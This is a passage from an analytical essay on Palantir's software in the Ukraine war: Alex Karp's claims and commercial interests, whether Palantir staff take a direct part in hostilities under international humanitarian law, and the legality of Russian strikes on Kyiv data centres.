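On the same day in 2023, Karp said Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine and asked who would be responsible for a mistake. He could argue that a toolmaker deserves credit for a good tool, while its users answer for what they do with it. But the toolmaker would then also have to accept blame for a bad tool, and Karp has been much more willing to claim credit than to accept blame.

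The amount of credit Karp claims for Palantir varies. In Kyiv he told UNITED24 Media that "we support war fighters and heroes" and that Palantir basks in the part of the glory "downstream from you guys winning". In the German interview, published a day later, he called the company's products "an operating system for war", according to a press report that the blogger paserbyp reposted. By July he was saying that Palantir's AI was the reason Ukrainians and Europeans had not yet lost to Russia, according to the partisan Russian outlet АПН, which summarised his conversation with the head of the German media group Axel Springer in *Алекс Карп сообщил, что искусственный интеллект "Палантира" даёт Украине и европейцам возможность* (2026).

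A company can build an operating system without seeing what people do with it, so Karp may be right both that the software is vital and that he has no access. But without access he is badly placed to say how vital it is, because the evidence would be in Ukraine's strike records, the kind of records he says he cannot see.

### The commercial interest

Palantir needed good news when the war began. It lost $101 million in the first quarter of 2022, more than investors expected, and its shares fell to a record low. Nine months later, in the week of the Hague summit, it reported its first profitable quarter, with net income of $31 million. Ukraine probably contributed little to that profit directly. According to AI Business, Palantir's government revenue grew 19% in 2022 while its total revenue grew 24%, so sales to other customers were growing faster.

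The war has been more useful as an advertisement because, as Bienvenue and colleagues note, firms can market what they have used there as "battle-tested". Karp used the war this way in the German interview, when he asked whether Europe was going to defend itself with "PowerPoint tested products". He was recommending Ukrainian technology there, but he also criticised Berlin for not buying Palantir's. He was blunter in November 2026, when he attacked countries that do not use the software. MOZ's *US-Software*, a German newspaper article about the attack, quotes him in its headline as calling many European decision-makers half idiots.

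Karp's commercial interest does not make his arguments wrong. Anyone can judge whether Ukraine has a right to defend itself without trusting him. His interest matters more when he makes factual claims that outsiders cannot check, such as that the software keeps Ukraine from losing or that it frightens China. Those claims are also the most likely to sell the software. In his favour, he was defending military work before 2022, even though this made the company somewhat less popular, and Palantir at first gave Ukraine its software for free. He probably believes most of what he says.

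### The backlash and the bodyguards

By 2026 Palantir's critics included some of its own staff. The OECD's *Palantir AI Systems Implicated in Human Rights Violations and Employee Dissent*, a machine-written digest of press coverage, lists articles from April about employees who wondered whether they were "the bad guys" and about thousands of people who wanted British ministers to cut ties with the company. These complaints were mostly about immigration enforcement, surveillance and public contracts, and had little to do with Ukraine.

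In November, Louis Mosley described an American backlash over Ukraine. Mukhina reported him as saying that people in Europe objected to Palantir's support for Israel. Karp's argument from self-defence is therefore most persuasive in Europe, where Ukraine is not the main complaint. But his appeal to Western unity has become harder to make there, because European governments are trying to rely less on the United States under Trump.

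In his latest, more personal defence of his role, Karp told Børsen that he travels with about 18 bodyguards because he is under serious threat. He said this is because Russia knows that Palantir plays a decisive role in the war. The Ukrainian news site Главком carried the remarks on 1 December in *Глава Palantir, чиї технології використовує Україна, пояснив, для чого найняв два десятки* (2026). Some evidence suggests that people at Palantir are in danger. American police recently arrested a Russian suspected of spying on its employees, photographing their laptop screens and tracking where they lived, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *力挺烏克蘭遭俄羅斯盯上 Palantir 執行長出門帶 18 名保鑣隨行* (2026).

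If the threat is as serious as Karp says, he is taking a real risk by supporting Ukraine, and commercial interest alone does not explain why he keeps talking about it. But the threat is weak evidence that Palantir's role is decisive, because Russia could have got that idea from Karp, who has said so publicly for years.

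## Whether Palantir or its employees take part in hostilities

Karp believes that Russia sees Palantir as an important enemy. Under the laws of war, that would not make the company or its staff lawful targets. Those laws classify people as combatants or civilians and things as military objectives or civilian objects, and a company is neither a person nor a thing. The question of whether Palantir is "in the war" may therefore mean whether the company is a party to the conflict, whether some of its employees take a direct part in the fighting, or whether an army may bomb a particular office or server. These questions usually need separate answers.

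Palantir is almost certainly not a party to the conflict. A party is a state or organised armed group that is itself fighting, and Palantir has no troops or weapons under its command. A company that fielded its own soldiers, as Russia's Wagner group did, might qualify. Supplying an army does not make a company an armed group, even if the army could not manage without the supplies.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets rules on which people and objects may be attacked. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Russia and Ukraine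 have both joined the Protocol, as the Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits* points out, so its rules bind them as treaty law.

### The three tests

The Protocol does not define "direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted experts for six years and published its Interpretive Guidance on the question in 2009. The Guidance is not binding, but lawyers commonly start from it. It sets three tests, and a civilian loses protection only if their conduct meets all of them.

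To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. Passing on tactical targeting information for an attack is enough, even if nobody dies.

The requirement of direct causation is harder to meet. The act must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that does so. A civilian who fires a missile causes the harm in one step, while picking out the target for the missile crew qualifies as an integral part of the operation. Work that merely builds up or maintains an army's ability to fight does not count, even if the army badly needs it. Weapons research, design and production usually fall into this category.

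Belligerent nexus means the act must be designed to help one side and harm the other. Refugees who block a road may seriously delay an army, but they don't meet this test because they aren't trying to help its enemy.

The Guidance uses bombs to illustrate the limits of direct causation. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack takes a direct part in hostilities, even if the attack is a day away and the crew will choose the target in flight. A civilian who moves bombs from a factory to a depot for unspecified later use does not. Software is harder to classify because an engineer can improve both tonight's attack and every later one with the same change.

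### Five people

Palantir has not published an account of what its individual employees do in Ukraine, so each of these cases relies on assumptions beyond the reported facts.

A Palantir engineer in Kyiv who helped Ukrainian officers work out which building held a Russian command post they planned to hit the next day would almost certainly be taking a direct part in hostilities, even if an officer gave the final order. The strike would harm Russian operations, the engineer would intend to help Ukraine, and the Guidance lists identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces as examples of direct participation. This case is hypothetical. Journalists have reported that Palantir's local staff work directly with Ukrainian officials, but not that they analyse targets for particular strikes.

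A colleague who adapts the software between operations is doing something closer to the ordinary work that Bergengruen described. If the colleague corrects the way the program reads radar images, and no planned attack depends on the correction, the work maintains Ukraine's capacity to fight and the colleague stays protected. Entering last night's drone losses into a route planner so that tonight's drones can avoid a Russian launcher is much more like loading the aircraft. Someone watching the colleague type could hardly tell the two tasks apart. CNN's report on the PRISMA planning platform showed Ukrainians operating it, and there is no published evidence that Palantir staff do the route-planning work.

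The developer in London maintains the general platform and, unlike the British engineers who helped to design the drone-routing program, is assumed to work only on code that goes to every customer. That work is too remote from any strike to count as direct participation in hostilities. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, similarly says that maintaining computer equipment in general is not direct participation, even if someone later uses it in the fighting.

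Location would matter more if the developer did help with a particular strike over a video link. Britain is not a party to the conflict, and a Russian attack in London would be a use of force against it. The UN Charter prohibits this unless the Security Council has authorised it or Russia can show that it is acting in self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether a private person's acts could ever justify a claim of self-defence. The attack would also probably start an armed conflict between Russia and Britain. Russia could instead protest to the British government, impose sanctions on the company or bring criminal charges against the developer.

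The mine-clearance employee is an easier case. The project has been reported, but the example assumes that the employee works only on farmland away from the front. Clearing a field for a farmer does no concrete harm to Russian operations and is not intended to do any. The answer would change if the employee used the same data to plan a path through a minefield for a Ukrainian assault, because the mines would then be part of a Russian defence.

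Karp runs Palantir and speaks for it, but assuming he does not help choose individual targets, he remains a protected civilian. His statements may show whose side he is on, but they do not cause the harm, and running a company that supplies an army builds up the army's capacity. He could still be hurt in a lawful attack on a military objective he was visiting.

### The dispute over causation

Most of these results depend on the Guidance's strict view of causation. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, would instead ask how critical an act is to "the direct application of violence against the enemy". He applied this idea after Israel targeted Iranian nuclear scientists during Operation Rising Lion in 2025. He argued that some weapons matter far more than others, so scientists working on the most important ones may be close enough to the fighting to lose protection. On the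 majority view, they stay protected unless they are integrated into a specific military operation.

Nils Melzer, the lawyer who wrote the Guidance for the ICRC, objects that an attacker could easily apply the criticality test in its own favour. He warns of "overly broad targeting policies, error, arbitrariness and abuse". Under this test, an army could justify killing a software engineer just by claiming that the software was vital.

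Schmitt is right that it seems odd to treat the designer of a nuclear warhead like the designer of a lorry. But his test would work badly for Palantir, because Karp's claim that the company plays a decisive role would become evidence against its engineers. The engineer who adapts the software between operations would be the most exposed, and Russia might even try to count the developer in London as taking part in hostilities.

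### What an analysis of the Iran war means for Ukraine

On 31 March 2026, a month after the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Palantir and 17 other American technology companies as "legitimate targets". They accused the companies of helping to design and track assassinations, told employees to evacuate, and warned people living within a kilometre to seek safety. Such a declaration has no basis in the laws of war, because naming a company is not enough to make its people and buildings lawful targets.

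In *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral candidate at Newcastle University, uses the list as a starting point for examining the status of Palantir's staff. Keskin Kalyon concludes that most are protected, including human resources staff and engineers who work on the company's general AI infrastructure, but that employees lose their protection while they operate Gotham or Maven, Palantir's AI system for the American military, to provide real-time tactical intelligence for specific operations. Keskin Kalyon also warns against inferring an employee's intentions from the company's contracts or its chief executive's statements.

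This is close to the Guidance, except on how specific an operation has to be. Keskin Kalyon suggests that an engineer operating the software within America's targeting campaign may be preparing a predetermined operation without knowing which strikes will follow. Keskin Kalyon draws on Melzer's example of a trainer who can take a direct part without knowing exactly when or where the trainees will attack. But that trainer is preparing people for a particular attack, whereas a campaign may contain thousands. In Ukraine, where the war has lasted more than four years, counting a whole campaign as one operation could expose almost everyone who keeps the military software running to attack. It is more sensible to count a planned night of drone launches as one operation.

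The conclusions about Iran apply more narrowly to Ukraine for other reasons too. The United States was fighting Iran, and its own forces used Palantir's products, but it is not a party to the war in Ukraine. Keskin Kalyon considers only employees in states that are parties to the conflict, so the analysis applies to Palantir's few staff in Kyiv but not to their colleagues in Britain or the United States. Ukrainians also appear to do most of the targeting work. If Karp is right that Palantir has no access to that work, few of its employees could supply real-time intelligence.

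### What participation would cost

Jonathan Horowitz, a legal adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, also assumes that technology workers are civilians. In Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War*, he argues that they lose protection only in exceptional circumstances. Ordinary vendor work, such as fixing faults, securing networks and selling licences, will rarely count as taking part in hostilities. He advises companies to check whether any of their staff might be participating, to warn them of the danger, and to separate military services from civilian ones where possible. To help keep its staff protected, a company could also tell the warring sides that its staff are not taking part. Karp has come close to doing the opposite by claiming responsibility for most of the targeting.

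An engineer who did take a direct part would lose protection from attack only while participating. That would include preparing for the specific operation and travelling to and from the place where the engineer carried it out, but not an evening at home. If the engineer started an automated task and left, there is a good argument that protection would return then, even if the program ran all night. Critics call this rule a "revolving door", because a civilian who helps with attacks every day regains protection each evening, whereas an enemy may attack a sleeping soldier. Defenders answer that a civilian at home poses no military threat.

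The rule also makes a lawful attack on one of Palantir's engineers difficult in practice. Russia would have to know what a particular person was doing at a particular time and, if in doubt, treat that person as a civilian. It would also have to consider everyone else in the building. Palantir's staff in Kyiv have mostly worked in co-working spaces, where the person at the next desk may have nothing to do with the war.

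Soldiers have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but civilians who take part in hostilities do not. If Russian forces captured the engineer who helped to find the command post, Russia could prosecute that engineer under its own criminal law, even if the command post was a lawful target. An engineer whom Ukraine had formally authorised to accompany its forces would be entitled to prisoner-of-war status but would still lack a soldier's immunity. Direct participation is not in itself a war crime, but knowingly helping with an attack on civilians could be, wherever the employee was.

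### The strikes on Kyiv's data centres

In 2026 the law on buildings and servers began to matter in practice. On 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf, the first documented case of commercial data centres being deliberately targeted in a military operation, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026). Ten days later Ageyev (2026), head of the Ukrainian cloud provider De Novo, reminded customers in *Drone Attack on AWS Data Centers. Why Cloud Architecture Matters* that clouds "live in physical data centers" with specific addresses. On 17 September Russia struck De Novo's data centre in Kyiv.

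The Russian defence ministry said the centre ran servers for military purposes and handled data, including intelligence, for Ukraine's armed forces. Its statement, carried by the state news agency RIA Novosti as *ВС России поразили крупный дата-центр в Киеве* (2026), did not mention Palantir. Sputnik, another state outlet, made the link the same day in *Russia Targets Palantir-Linked Data Center in Ukraine, Complicating Kill Chain Targeting* (2026). It wrote that Palantir drew on the centre's data, and quoted a retired Russian colonel, Anatoliy Matviychuk, who said the strike would eliminate databases used to target Russian facilities. Sputnik offered no document or technical evidence, and there appears to be no independent confirmation. When Russia hit De Novo again on 30 September, the ministry gave another reason, calling the centre one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic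 for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

The link to Palantir might matter less than Sputnik's headline suggests. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Schmitt and Klonowska explain that whether an object is a military objective depends on how an army uses it, or certainly will use it, and not on whom its owner has contracts with. If De Novo stored Ukrainian military intelligence, it probably qualified as a military objective whether or not Palantir's software ran there. If the centre's only connection with Palantir was the data for choosing which schools should get bomb shelters, that connection would not make it a target.

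Russia's claims do not establish which of these was true. An attacker must have enough information before it strikes and, if in doubt, must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. The ministry may have had good intelligence that it chose not to publish. Its two explanations are compatible, since a data centre can both store intelligence and carry military traffic, but outsiders have only the ministry's word for them. The same standard applies to Ukraine, which has attacked data centres in Russia. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions raised by both sides' attacks.

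Russia also has to justify its attack on each building separately. It hit several data centres within days, and the defence ministry said on 26 September that such centres process and transmit intelligence for Ukraine's forces. That may be true of only some of them. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, written about Ukrainian strikes on a Russian online retailer's warehouses, summarises Schmitt's view that the law assesses the individual target and not a sector or network. He also excludes psychological advantage from the definition of a military objective. This makes the ministry's post of 27 September, which showed a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!", awkward for Russia. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported the post. It fits Zelensky's accusation that Russia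 was trying to cut Ukrainians off from the internet, though a joke does not prove an unlawful purpose.

Even when a data centre is a military objective, the attacker must take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if it expects that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. States disagree about whether to count damage to civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel do not count it, because they treat a building that cannot be attacked in part as a military objective as a whole. The ICRC would count it. On either view, the attacker must count harm to people inside and nearby.

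Several of the Ukrainian centres were in office buildings. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reported that the attack on 25 September killed people and disrupted internet access for 100,000 households. Zelensky said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes Kyiv data center twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026) that a strike on another centre two days later injured three people, two of them children. The deaths and injuries belong in the calculation to the extent that Russia could have expected them. Losing the internet counts only if it leads to death, injury or physical damage, for example because someone cannot call an ambulance.

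The company Datagroup said that its services kept running from other sites after the strike on 25 September. If its military customers also had backups, Russia gained less from the attack, which made any civilian deaths harder to justify. On 19 October a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup centre beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Russia had to judge that strike separately, based on the centre's military use and the likely civilian harm in October.
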